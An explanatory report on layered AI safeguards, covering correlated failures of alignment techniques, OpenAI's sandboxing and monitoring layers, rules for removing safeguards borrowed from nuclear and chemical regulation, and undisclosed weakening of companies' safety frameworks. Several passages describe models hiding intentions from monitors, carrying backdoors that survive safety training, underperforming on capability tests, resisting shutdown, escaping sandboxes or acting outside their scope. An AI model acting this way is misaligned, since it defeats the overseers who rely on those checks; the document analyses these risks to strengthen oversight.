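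| Training on a narrow bad task spreads to general misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every condition that threatens human feedback also threatens AI feedback, so adding AI feedback to human feedback gives little extra protection against those conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness, the last in the table. Dung and Mai therefore think combining these two could be especially valuable.

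That recommendation is speculative. The argument that debate would expose a deceptive model relies on mathematical results under idealised assumptions, and Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general-purpose system trained with debate. They also don't know whether it would combine well with current training methods. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, doesn't have the last weakness in the table. But it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for some time, so companies would have a strong reason not to use it.

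All these verdicts are judgements, which Dung and Mai call highly exploratory and uncertain. A "yes" means a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques marked "yes" may fail at very different rates. Dung and Mai are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems. In their table they rate it as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. The analysis is useful as a list of shared causes of failure to test for, but it can't be used to calculate a *β*.

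In at least one experiment, several techniques failed together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues on models with a hidden "backdoor", which made them misbehave only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training, including human feedback, could not reliably remove the backdoor, even in combination. The researchers planted it deliberately, so the result shows that joint failure is possible, but not how often it would arise by accident.

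Dung and Mai study only techniques that shape the model itself. They leave out monitoring and other outside controls, but suggest that these could add protection because they work so differently.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's November 2026 post on managing frontier risk describes combining four layers of protection: model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring. The company relies most on containment and monitoring during research, and gives alignment and system-level safeguards more weight as a model gains wider access.

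IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, says that frontier models now train without live internet access, in sandboxes with limited permissions and virtual machines, behind further network and cloud boundaries. In internal deployment, employees can connect a model to more of the internet, the company's code, its Slack messages and its infrastructure. In external deployment, OpenAI has to protect against public misuse as well as misalignment, and on a much larger scale.

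Each shift changes the expected number of events. For H2, an agent acting outside its scope, the company in the worked example expected 0.12 events a year. Suppose employees need the agent to have wider access, and network isolation now misses 50% of its attempts instead of 2%. With nothing else changed, the company should expect 3 events a year. To get back to 0.12, better alignment would have to reduce the agent's attempts from 20 a year to 0.8. Monitoring would also have to work as well as before on the remaining attempts, which it might not do if the model has learned to hide its intentions.

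OpenAI's layers differ from one another, which is a reason to expect some independence. A virtual machine restricts a program whatever its purpose. IT之家 also describes a system called Control Room, which can stop further model output from a research job within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having its own working off switch.

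But the layers may also fail for the same reasons, most obviously the model's own ability. A more capable model may be better at escaping a sandbox, avoiding a monitor and passing an alignment test. OpenAI says monitoring depends partly on how easy the model is to monitor, which links that layer to alignment. It concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone can't contain a highly capable model. This is a good reason to have other layers, but it doesn't show how well they work when the sandbox has failed.

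Listing four layers asserts that they are independent but does not show it. To do that, OpenAI would need to measure how well each layer works on cases that got past the others. For instance, it could check how often monitoring catches misbehaviour from models that had passed their alignment tests.

Measuring even one layer is difficult. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. A model may notice that it is in a test and act differently. In one study, OpenAI found that models which often did this respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The tests are therefore useful for comparing models, but they don't provide the actual miss rate that the product rule needs.

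Outside assessors may provide better evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and, if so, whether the existing safeguards would detect it. This is close to the conditional question that the product rule requires. METR will assess alignment and monitoring separately on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If METR doesn't connect the two results, readers still won't know how often the layers fail together. The assessors had not yet published their reports when ITPro wrote in November.

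Any joint miss rate may also go out of date quickly. In its September 2026 guidelines on training, OpenAI says that new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard for AI safety cases to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. For the same reason, two layers that failed independently with one model might not fail independently with its successor.

### How much a correlated safeguard is worth

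Correlated safeguards can still reduce risk, as they do in the worked example. If the company switched off the classifier, H1 would rise from 1.2 to 3.0 events a year, so the classifier prevents 1.8 events a year even though it misses 40% of what reaches it. That is nearly two-thirds of the 2.85 events a year that the company expected it to prevent when it assumed the safeguards were independent.

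This is a convincing reason to keep using the classifier, but it doesn't make the original safety case valid. Residual risk depends on the events that get through, and there are eight times as many of those as the safety case estimated. If the company had promised to stay below 0.5 events a year, its calculations would have shown it meeting that limit when it was actually exceeding it. The safety case should treat the classifier as dividing the risk by 2.5 instead of 20.

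Correlation between safeguards also affects which one the company should add next. Suppose it could add a second classifier, trained on much the same data, that would miss 80% of what gets past all the existing safeguards. H1 would fall from 1.2 to 0.96 events a year. If staff instead telephoned the organisations behind high-risk accounts, and this missed half of the remaining attempts for reasons unrelated to the other safeguards' failures, H1 would fall to 0.6. The second classifier might easily look better if each measure were tested by itself.

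Dung and Mai make the same point about research, arguing that developers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve. If models began to resist shutdown, for instance, it would help to have a training method ready that made resistance less likely.

The company would still have to check that the telephone calls were independent of account vetting. Someone who passed vetting with a stolen identity might also answer the phone convincingly, so the calls could miss far more than half of the attackers who get past vetting. A red team could test this by opening accounts under false identities and waiting for the call.

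## When is it justified to downgrade or remove a safeguard?

Telephoning the organisations behind high-risk accounts costs money, and a manager might suggest paying for it by dropping account vetting or cutting back on monitoring. Whether that is reasonable depends on the proposed change and the reasons for it.

### Five acts

| Act | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw credit | The safeguard stays on, but the safety case stops counting on it. | Staff keep monitoring running and calculate the risk as if it caught nothing. |
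| Narrow the scope | The safeguard covers fewer users, requests or products. | Trusted customers skip the output classifier. |
| Downgrade | The safeguard has to meet a lower standard, for example of testing or reliability. | The red team attacks the classifier once a year instead of once a month. |
| Suspend | The safeguard goes off for a limited time or purpose, with a stated condition for its return. | Engineers switch monitoring off for a week while they replace its servers. |
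| Retire | The safeguard goes off for good, after the developer has shown that the remaining risk is acceptable. | The company stops vetting accounts. |

Withdrawing credit for a safeguard while leaving it running raises the estimated risk without changing the actual risk. If the company in the worked example stops counting on monitoring, its estimate rises from 0.27 to 0.90 events a year, and it may have to add another safeguard. For instance, if less of newer models' planning appears in the reasoning they write before answering, a developer should stop counting on a monitor that reads this reasoning, but can leave it on in case it still catches something.

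Narrowing a safeguard's scope can raise the risk more than people expect. Suppose the company exempts a fifth of its traffic from the output classifier, and attackers are spread evenly across the traffic. Of the 10 attempts a year that reach this stage, 2 now skip the classifier, which misses 5% of the other 8. So 2.4 attempts get through instead of 0.5. Monitoring reduces these to 0.72 H1 events (serious help with a weapon) a year, almost five times the original 0.15. Exempting only well-vetted customers should add less risk, unless attackers learn to pose as them.

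A downgraded safeguard works as well as before at first, but the downgrade does harm later if a fault goes unnoticed for longer. If the classifier breaks, the expected rate of H1 events rises from 0.15 to 3.0 a year. A monthly test would find the fault after two weeks on average, by which time the company should expect about 0.12 extra events. A yearly test would find it after six months on average, by which time the company should expect about 1.4.

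Suspending monitoring for a week adds about 0.012 events, while retiring it adds 0.63 every year. The added risk from a one-week suspension is reasonable to accept for new servers if monitoring does resume after the week. If nobody states the condition for resuming it, monitoring could stay off for years without anyone having made the case for retiring it.

### Five grounds

The clearest reason to remove a safeguard is that the hazard no longer exists. If the company closes its public chatbot, nobody can use it to plan an attack, and the classifier that checks its replies is no longer needed. The evidence is an inspection of the system showing that the accounts no longer work, business customers have lost their separate connection, and no other product relies on the same classifier. A hazard can also shrink because of changes outside the company. The AI Security Institute mentions hardening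 critical infrastructure against cyberattacks as an alternative way to manage the risk. It also warns that the steps toward harm that don't involve AI can get easier, so this kind of reduction may not last.

A year without an H1 event is much weaker evidence, because the company has an 86% chance of such a year with all its safeguards on and would still have a 61% chance with monitoring switched off.

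The developer may instead make an inability argument, which uses tests with the safeguards off to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The test results can mislead if the model underperforms on purpose, or if outsiders later build tools that make it more capable. The argument also applies only to the model tested, so suspending a classifier until the next model arrives is safer than retiring it.

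Removing a safeguard may be justified if another already does the same job. To show this, testers have to test the remaining safeguards on the attempts that this one now stops. Even a good result can mislead when two teams act separately. One team might drop refusal training because the classifier is still there, which raises H1 from 0.15 to 0.75 events a year. Another might drop the classifier because refusal training is still there, which alone would raise H1 from 0.15 to 3.0. If both go ahead, H1 rises to 15.

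A company may want to downgrade or remove a safeguard because it seems not to work. To test this, the company should compare attacks with the safeguard on and off, using testers as skilled as the attackers it is meant to stop. Never having caught anything is poor evidence that a safeguard doesn't work, because a monitoring rule written for an event that happens once in 20 years should raise no alerts in about 19 years out of 20. A high miss rate isn't enough either. Vetting misses half of all attackers, but the company would have twice as many H1 events without it. If the safeguard has failed because of a bug, the company should fix the bug. It should withdraw credit for the safeguard as soon as it has doubts, since that doesn't reduce actual safety, and take longer to decide whether to switch the safeguard off.

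The last ground is that the safeguard costs more than it is worth. Dividing its yearly cost by the number of events it prevents each year gives the average harm per event at which it breaks even. Suppose vetting costs $3 million a year. If the safeguards fail independently, vetting prevents 0.15 events a year and breaks even at $20 million of damage per event. If refusal training and the classifier fail together as badly as in the correlated version of the example, vetting prevents 1.2 events a year and breaks even at $2.5 million. An error about correlation could therefore reverse the decision. The decision-makers also need to guard against a bias toward removing vetting, because their company pays for it every month while strangers would suffer most of the harm from an attack.

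### Rules for change in the nuclear industry

American reactor owners have a written procedure for asking to relax a safety requirement. It appears in the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, which sets out five principles:

1. The change complies with current regulations, unless the owner is explicitly asking for an exemption.
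2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The owner monitors the effects afterwards.

The owner has to satisfy all five. A low calculated risk can't rescue a change that strips out a layer of defence.

The guide describes a looser policy that the NRC rejected. It would have let owners drop any measure that wasn't needed for adequate protection, provided the measure did little to reduce risk or its benefits didn't justify its cost. The NRC decided against it because the analysis was uncertain and new safety problems kept emerging even in a mature industry. Both reasons apply more strongly to AI, where the analysis is cruder and the technology changes every few months.

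Before changing a requirement, the owner should consider why it was there. The engineer who inherited an unexplained filter could not do this. The guide then divides defence in depth into seven considerations. The owner has to preserve a reasonable balance among the layers, avoid relying too heavily on procedures in place of equipment, and keep enough redundancy, independence and diversity. The change must also leave adequate protection against common-cause failures, several barriers against the release of radioactive material, and sufficient defence against human error, and the plant must still meet the intent of its design criteria. Risk calculations can inform these judgements but can't settle them alone, because they leave out failures that nobody has foreseen.

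The consideration about procedures is particularly relevant to AI. The NRC would want an owner to justify a change like replacing an automatic block with a rule that staff will review suspicious chats.

The guide gives rough bands for the size of the increase in core damage frequency, the calculated chance per year that an accident damages the reactor core.

| Increase per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
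|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the total |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

The limits for a large early release of radioactivity are ten times stricter. The NRC calls the boundaries indicative and says its staff examine a request more closely the nearer it comes to one. Even in the lowest band, if there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000, the owner should look for ways to reduce the risk instead of adding to it.

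Small increases in risk can add up, so decision-makers also have to track the cumulative effect of successive changes. When an owner bundles several changes together, improvements against unlikely events such as earthquakes can't offset extra risk from more likely ones. AI developers may find cumulative tracking difficult. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe the controls that enforce access limits, command lists and sandboxes, but not who writes the policies behind them. Code reviewers check each change separately, so the combined effect of a long series of changes may go unnoticed.

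### When an owner needs permission

Reviewing every change to a reactor would overwhelm the nuclear regulator. The US federal rule 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets a reactor owner make some changes without prior approval. Changes include removals as well as modifications and additions. The owner must get the licence amended first if a change meets any of eight criteria.

Four of these concern accidents and malfunctions that the plant's safety report already covers. The owner needs approval if the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of an accident or malfunction. Two more apply if the change could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. Another applies if the change would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against radioactive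 release.

The remaining criterion is a departure from the method of evaluation in the safety report. It prevents an owner from making a change look harmless by switching to a more lenient calculation. An AI developer could similarly replace a hard red-team test with an easy one shortly before loosening a safeguard, so a sensible internal rule would require approval for the new test too.

Owners must record why each change didn't need approval and report their changes to the NRC at least every 24 months. An outsider can therefore check the decisions later, though possibly not until two years after the equipment was removed.

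"Minimal" is hard to define. NRC staff proposed to accept an increase in an accident's consequences if it used up no more than a tenth of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory guideline, subject to a further limit. Critics complained in a 1999 letter in the NRC's collection that the figure lacked sufficient justification even though staff and industry agreed on it. Seven changes in a row, each using up a tenth of the remaining gap, would use up more than half of the original gap.

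The NRC may soon relax the rule. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), a July 2026 proposal would let owners use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal. Owners with an acceptable programme for validating their methods could also change some of those methods without NRC review. A Nuclear Innovation Alliance timeline (2026) listed the final rule for 29 December 2026. There is a case for trusting reactor owners' calculations further because they have detailed risk models and decades of operating data. AI companies would struggle to make the same case for numbers that come largely from expert judgement.

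### Rules for change in chemical plants

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, requires chemical plants to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. "Replacements in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one, are exempt. Before any other change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last, and who must authorise it. Workers affected by the change must be trained before the process restarts.

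A new version of a classifier needs the full procedure because it may miss different attacks from the old one. An engineer at an AI company could easily apply the exception by mistake, treating the new version as a replacement in kind because it has the same name and sits in the same place.

IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) sets rules for modifying and decommissioning automatic safety systems in the process industries. Before a plant starts removing a system, it must get authorisation, identify the hazards affected, update its hazard and risk assessment, and consider how the removal will affect neighbouring units and shared services. Any safety functions still needed must keep working during the removal. After a modification, the plant must show by testing that the parts it did not mean to change still work.

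IEC also advises plants to review changes to other equipment or to the process itself, because these can alter how often the safety system has to act. The AI equivalent is a new model, which may produce ten times as many dangerous replies for an unchanged classifier to catch.

### A procedure for removing a safeguard

An AI company can combine these rules into one procedure:

1. List every hazard that the safeguard acts on, and find out why somebody added it.
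2. Recalculate the risk of each hazard without it, using miss rates measured on the attempts that get past the other safeguards.
3. Check whether the remaining safeguards depend on it, and whether they could all fail for one reason.
4. Get written approval from the risk owner for every affected hazard.
5. Remove the safeguard in a way that staff can quickly reverse.
6. Monitor early signs of trouble as well as actual harm.
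7. Set a trigger for the safeguard's return, and name the person who will act on it.

Staff should agree on the trigger before they switch off any safeguard, because it is much harder to agree on what counts as a bad result after one has occurred.

Suppose the team that runs the chatbot wants to remove activity monitoring. It calculates that its own hazard, H1, would rise from 0.15 to 0.50 events a year, an increase of 0.35. The register shows that monitoring also acts on H2, an agent exceeding its authorised scope, which would rise from 0.12 to 0.40. The full increase is 0.63, almost twice what the team calculated. The risk owner for H2, who may not have heard of the proposal, also has to approve the removal.

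These figures don't include another use of monitoring, which is to supply much of the information the company would need in step 6. Without monitoring, it would be harder to tell whether removing it was a mistake.

For account vetting, the result depends on step 2. Removing vetting would double H1 in either case, but the increase would be 0.15 (from 0.15 to 0.30) with independent failures and 1.2 (from 1.2 to 2.4) with the correlated miss rates. Vetting's risk achievement worth (the risk without it divided by the present risk) rises only from 1.6 to 1.9, so it barely reflects this difference.

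If the company has promised to keep H1 below 0.5 events a year, the removal seems acceptable under the independent figures. A rule with the NRC's proportions would be stricter, because the largest increase the NRC would normally consider in the middle band of its guide is a tenth of the limit on the total. Here that is 0.05 events a year, so even an increase of 0.15 would be too large. Those proportions have no special authority outside nuclear power, but they would stop a company from using up its whole margin on one or two removals. Under the correlated figures, H1 is already over the limit and the company should be adding safeguards.

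Step 3 makes the proposal look worse. Monitoring works partly by banning accounts, and vetting makes it hard for a banned user to open another account. If removing vetting made bans easy to evade, and monitoring then missed 60% of attempts instead of 30%, H1 would reach 4.8 events a year in the correlated case, four times its present level. More people might also try once they learned that the company no longer checked who they were.

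The manager originally proposed dropping vetting to fund the telephone calls. If the calls stop half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, and monitoring works as well as before, this swap leaves H1 unchanged at 1.2. Keeping vetting and adding the calls lowers H1 to 0.6. On these figures, the swap should fail before it reaches the approval stage.

If it had passed, the company could have begun by letting a random 5% of new accounts skip vetting. Using the correlated figures, this would add about 0.06 events a year, assuming monitoring is unaffected and attackers can't tell which accounts will skip vetting. Staff would keep the vetting system up to date in the meantime, because a safeguard that has gone a year without maintenance may not work when staff switch it back on, particularly a classifier that has missed a year of new jailbreaks.

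Early signs are useful because actual events are rare. Vetting lets 50 attempts a year through to refusal training, which stops 40 of them. If the company removed vetting entirely, it should expect 100 attempts and 80 refusals a year, or 20 refusals a quarter. It could set the trigger at 30 refusals in a quarter. If the number of attackers hadn't changed, chance would produce at least that many in about 2% of quarters. Staff would have to separate real attempts from innocent questions about biology. The count would also miss attacks that get past the model's refusals.

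### When a justification expires

A sound justification for removing a safeguard can become wrong within months. In most industries, engineers write the safety case before the system goes into use and seldom revise it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., December 2024) proposes an alternative for AI, using two ideas from work on self-driving cars. The first is safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. The second is checkable safety arguments, which are written so that software can trace which other claims depend on a given claim. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the software flags the affected parts of the argument, and people decide what to do.

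If the company had retired vetting, it could attach indicators like these to its reasons:

| Reason for removing vetting | Indicator | The reason expires when |
|---|---|---|
| The number of attackers has not grown. | Refused weapon requests per quarter | There are 30 or more. |
| The classifier stops most of what refusal training misses. | Miss rate on fresh replies that got past refusal training | It exceeds 5%. |
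| Bans still work without vetting. | Share of banned red-team members who get back in within a week | It exceeds 10%. |

The thresholds are invented, but the layout is useful because an engineer who sees the second indicator cross its threshold knows which reason has failed and can look up everything else that relied on it.

The 2025 misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues relies on a broader signal, the developer's running estimate of overall risk. This estimate can catch problems that nobody wrote an indicator for. It is less helpful for deciding what to restore, because it could rise due to a new jailbreak, more attackers or the removal of a safeguard six months earlier. A developer would do well to use both the estimate and specific indicators.

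Neither approach can fix a bad argument, and Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that getting the original argument right remains a challenge, especially for severe risks. They demonstrate their approach on a template for cyberattack risks, not on a system in use. An indicator also has to change before the harm occurs, so a quarterly count is useless for an agent that can do its damage in minutes.

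### Can fewer safeguards be safer?

Some safeguards also do harm, which the example has so far ignored. A classifier that blocks discussion of viruses also blocks people who are developing vaccines. If the service handles 10 million chats a day and the classifier wrongly blocks one in 10,000, it turns away 1,000 legitimate chats a day to stop a handful of attacks a year. This may be worth it if the attacks are terrible enough, but it harms the people who are turned away, and some of them will move to a model with weaker safeguards.

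Too many alarms can also weaken a safeguard. Suppose monitoring flags one chat in 100,000 for human review, which is 100 a day, or 36,500 a year. In the worked example, fewer than one real case a year reaches monitoring, so reviewers will see only false alarms for months and start to skim. If the system flags 90% of real cases but reviewers recognise only half of those, monitoring stops 45% of real cases. Raising the threshold for flagging would loosen the safeguard on paper, but it might still flag 80% of real cases while producing a tenth as many alarms. If reviewers then recognise 90% of the real cases flagged, monitoring stops 72%.

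In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security in three ways. Each new guard is another insider who could help thieves. Guards may also take less care because they assume a colleague will catch whatever they miss. And managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks.

All of these have counterparts in AI. A monitoring model with access to every conversation is one more system that an attacker could take over. A human reviewer may approve a chat because the classifier has already passed it, and a company with four layers of protection may release a model that it would have held back with two. Extra safety equipment can also cause an accident directly. In 1966, metal plates added to the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of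 the fuel melted.

Sagan's argument is a good reason to test for these effects, but it doesn't establish how common they are in AI systems. The company could measure reviewers' complacency by slipping known dangerous chats into the review queue, with and without a note that the classifier had cleared them. If reviewers miss more of the chats with the note, hiding it would be a better remedy than removing the classifier.

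The disaster at Bhopal in India shows how dangerous it can be to remove safeguards. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at a Union Carbide pesticide plant. The reaction released roughly 40 tonnes of gas over the city, killing thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the liquid cold, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. But managers had shut down the refrigeration months earlier, the scrubber was on standby, and the flare was out of use because workers had disconnected a corroded pipe.

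Union Carbide blamed sabotage for the water, which many others dispute, but the safeguards were in the same condition either way. The scrubber and flare were probably too small to cope with such a large release even in working order. Refrigeration might have slowed the reaction and given people more time. Someone could have given a separate reason for each outage: the plant wasn't making the chemical at the time, electricity and coolant cost money, and pipes need repair. A check that considered one safeguard at a time might have approved all three outages.

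Technical specifications for American reactors limit the plant's exposure to risk while equipment is out of service. An AI company could start more simply, by keeping a live list of every safeguard that is off, sorted by hazard, and requiring staff to check it before they suspend another. If all other safeguards are running and failures are independent, suspending vetting for a month adds about 0.01 H1 events. If the classifier is also off that month, suspending vetting adds 0.25.

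## What have AI developers done when they loosened safeguards, and what must they disclose?

Most of the known cases are changes to AI companies' promises about safeguards, because outsiders can compare versions of a safety policy but can rarely see a company loosen a classifier. A company can weaken a promise without switching off any safeguard. The best-documented operational cases come from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed training and had to decide when to proceed.

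### OpenAI's 2025 framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, listed persuasion among the dangerous abilities the company tracked. The hazard is that a model could manipulate large numbers of people, for instance before an election. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would address the risk through its Model Spec (a written description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

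OpenAI dropped persuasion because it adopted a new test for which risks its framework should cover. A tracked risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which criterion persuasion fails, and it included no test results on persuasion. The last criterion is a reasonable guess, because people may have time to notice a propaganda campaign and respond. That would justify a different kind of safeguard, but it doesn't make the hazard smaller. Persuasion no longer has a High level that would trigger safeguards before release, however persuasive the models become.

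The same update lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

There is a sensible argument for this. If nine in ten of the people a classifier turns away can get the same help from a rival's model, the classifier prevents only a tenth as many attacks as before but still blocks just as many vaccine researchers. However, every developer can reason this way about the others, and each will find that its own small step adds little risk. OpenAI's conditions apply to each adjustment separately, whereas the US nuclear regulator also tracks how successive changes add up. The conditions also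 don't cover what happens if the rival later repairs its safeguards, so OpenAI's could stay loose after the reason for loosening them has gone.

OpenAI listed this clause in its changelog, but it did not list every change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that OpenAI had also dropped a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access to its models before release. None of the changelog's 12 items mentions this. The new version leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion.

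### Anthropic's protections and its pledge to pause

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which guard against theft of the model's weights and use of the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require these protections, but could no longer rule it out. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed the model did not require them.

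This exit condition is unusually clear because Anthropic named the hazard and the kind of evidence that would satisfy the condition, which amounts to an inability argument. The condition applies only to Opus 4, so a successor would need its own tests.

About a week before it applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders. The timing raises the suspicion that the company fitted the standard to the protections it had managed to build. Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every change marked, so critics easily found the revision.

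Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in stages. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic instead promised to "act promptly" to reduce the interim risk if it couldn't put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately. The chief executive and another senior officer could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of that revision.

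Anthropic dropped two firmer promises in version 3.0, in February 2026. It had said that it would pause the training of a model comparable to one that needed ASL-3 security until the security was in place, and that in some circumstances it would delete a model's weights. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

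Anthropic said it wanted unilateral commitments that were difficult but achievable, and that the whole industry would have to address some risks together. The hazards were the same, but Anthropic had changed its view of how much one company's pause would reduce them and what drawbacks it would have. If a careful company stops and a careless one reaches the same point a few months later, the pause may achieve little or even leave the world worse off. But a promise that lapses when rivals catch up gives the least protection in a close race, when companies have the most reason to skimp on safety. Outsiders also can't easily check whether Anthropic believes it has a lead.

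Anthropic's published account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words, but it omits 27 of the 86 material changes that Zhu identified, even in general terms. In one of these, Anthropic dropped its commitment to maintain a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards but for which it had not yet settled thresholds. The list resembles the "not yet analysed" rows of a hazard register, which are the easiest to lose because no safeguard depends on them yet.

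### How often companies announce what they loosen

Twelve developers published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of each developer's framework. The collection has 43 files, nine of which replaced an earlier file without a new version label. Seven of the developers had at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced each commitment across 12 pairs of successive versions, producing 710 entries.

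A commitment here is any statement that binds the company to a practice, from "must" down to "may". The coders looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. They also recorded new commitments. They counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how binding it is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result.

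The coders then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. If so, they marked the change as announced. If the account mentioned the topic but not the direction or substance of the change, they marked the change as partly announced. If the account didn't mention even the topic, they marked the change as silent.

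These examples show the range:

| Company and date of new version | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | What the company told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026 | Not to release a "high" risk model externally | To release one only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower | The changelog states the change. |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example | The same threshold, without the number | The announcement says that the company sharpened its definitions. |
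| Microsoft, 2026 | To discuss improvements to the framework every six months | To discuss them at least every twelve months | The changelog mentions "adjusting" the schedule. |
| xAI, June 2026 | To deploy systems only if they are dishonest less than half the time on a particular test | To apply criteria with no such number | xAI published no account. |

Meta's change is the ordinary move from an inability argument to a control argument, although it looks alarming in a table. Meta now asks for strong additional evidence that the safeguards will withstand attack. DeepMind's change is smaller but arguably worse, since outsiders can't check "substantially" the way they could have checked a doubling.

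For the eight revisions that came with an account, Zhu found:

| Revision | Material changes | Silent or only partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
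| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| **All eight** | **392** | **64%** | **30%** |

Across all 12 pairs, companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. xAI made 43 of those 230 changes without publishing any account of them. Of the other 187, the companies failed to clearly announce 130 (70%). The share was lower for strengthened commitments, where they failed to clearly announce 28 of 54 (52%).

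That gap narrows a great deal if partly announced changes count as disclosed. Companies then said nothing about 61 of the 187 weakenings (33%) and 16 of the 54 strengthenings (30%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. They omitted weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but described the weakenings more vaguely, in phrases like "adjusting the update cadence". Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about new measures they have championed.

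The coding has a serious limitation, which Zhu acknowledges. Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded anything independently. Two further Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had become weaker. They agreed much less on whether the company had announced it, falling below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Re-examining the disputed entries cut the share of silent changes from 53% to 30%, while the broader figure moved only from 67% to 64%. The broader figure is therefore the safer one to quote. (Anthropic makes Claude and is also one of the companies that Zhu assessed, though it doesn't come out of the study especially well.)

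The percentages also depend on how Zhu counts changes. Counting sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the share without a clear announcement to 49%. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened when a company strengthened one part of it and weakened another. Leaving out these mixed cases lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%.

### Narrowing what a safeguard covers

Some less publicized revisions kept a safeguard but applied it to fewer models. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI says that it will ordinarily not require extra safety measures for a model that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold. The changelog doesn't mention this footnote. The exemption saves staff from repeating tests on a smaller copy of a harmless model. However, fine-tuning can add skills, and a model just below the threshold for hacking might cross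 it after training on hacking exercises. The word "ordinarily" allows OpenAI to make an exception for such a model, but staff would have to think to check for it.

Meta went further in March 2025, when it replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different text but kept the version number. The original covered models that match or exceed the abilities of existing frontier models, and the replacement dropped those that only match them. Zhu treats this as a material change. A reader who had downloaded the earlier file would have had no reason to look for another.

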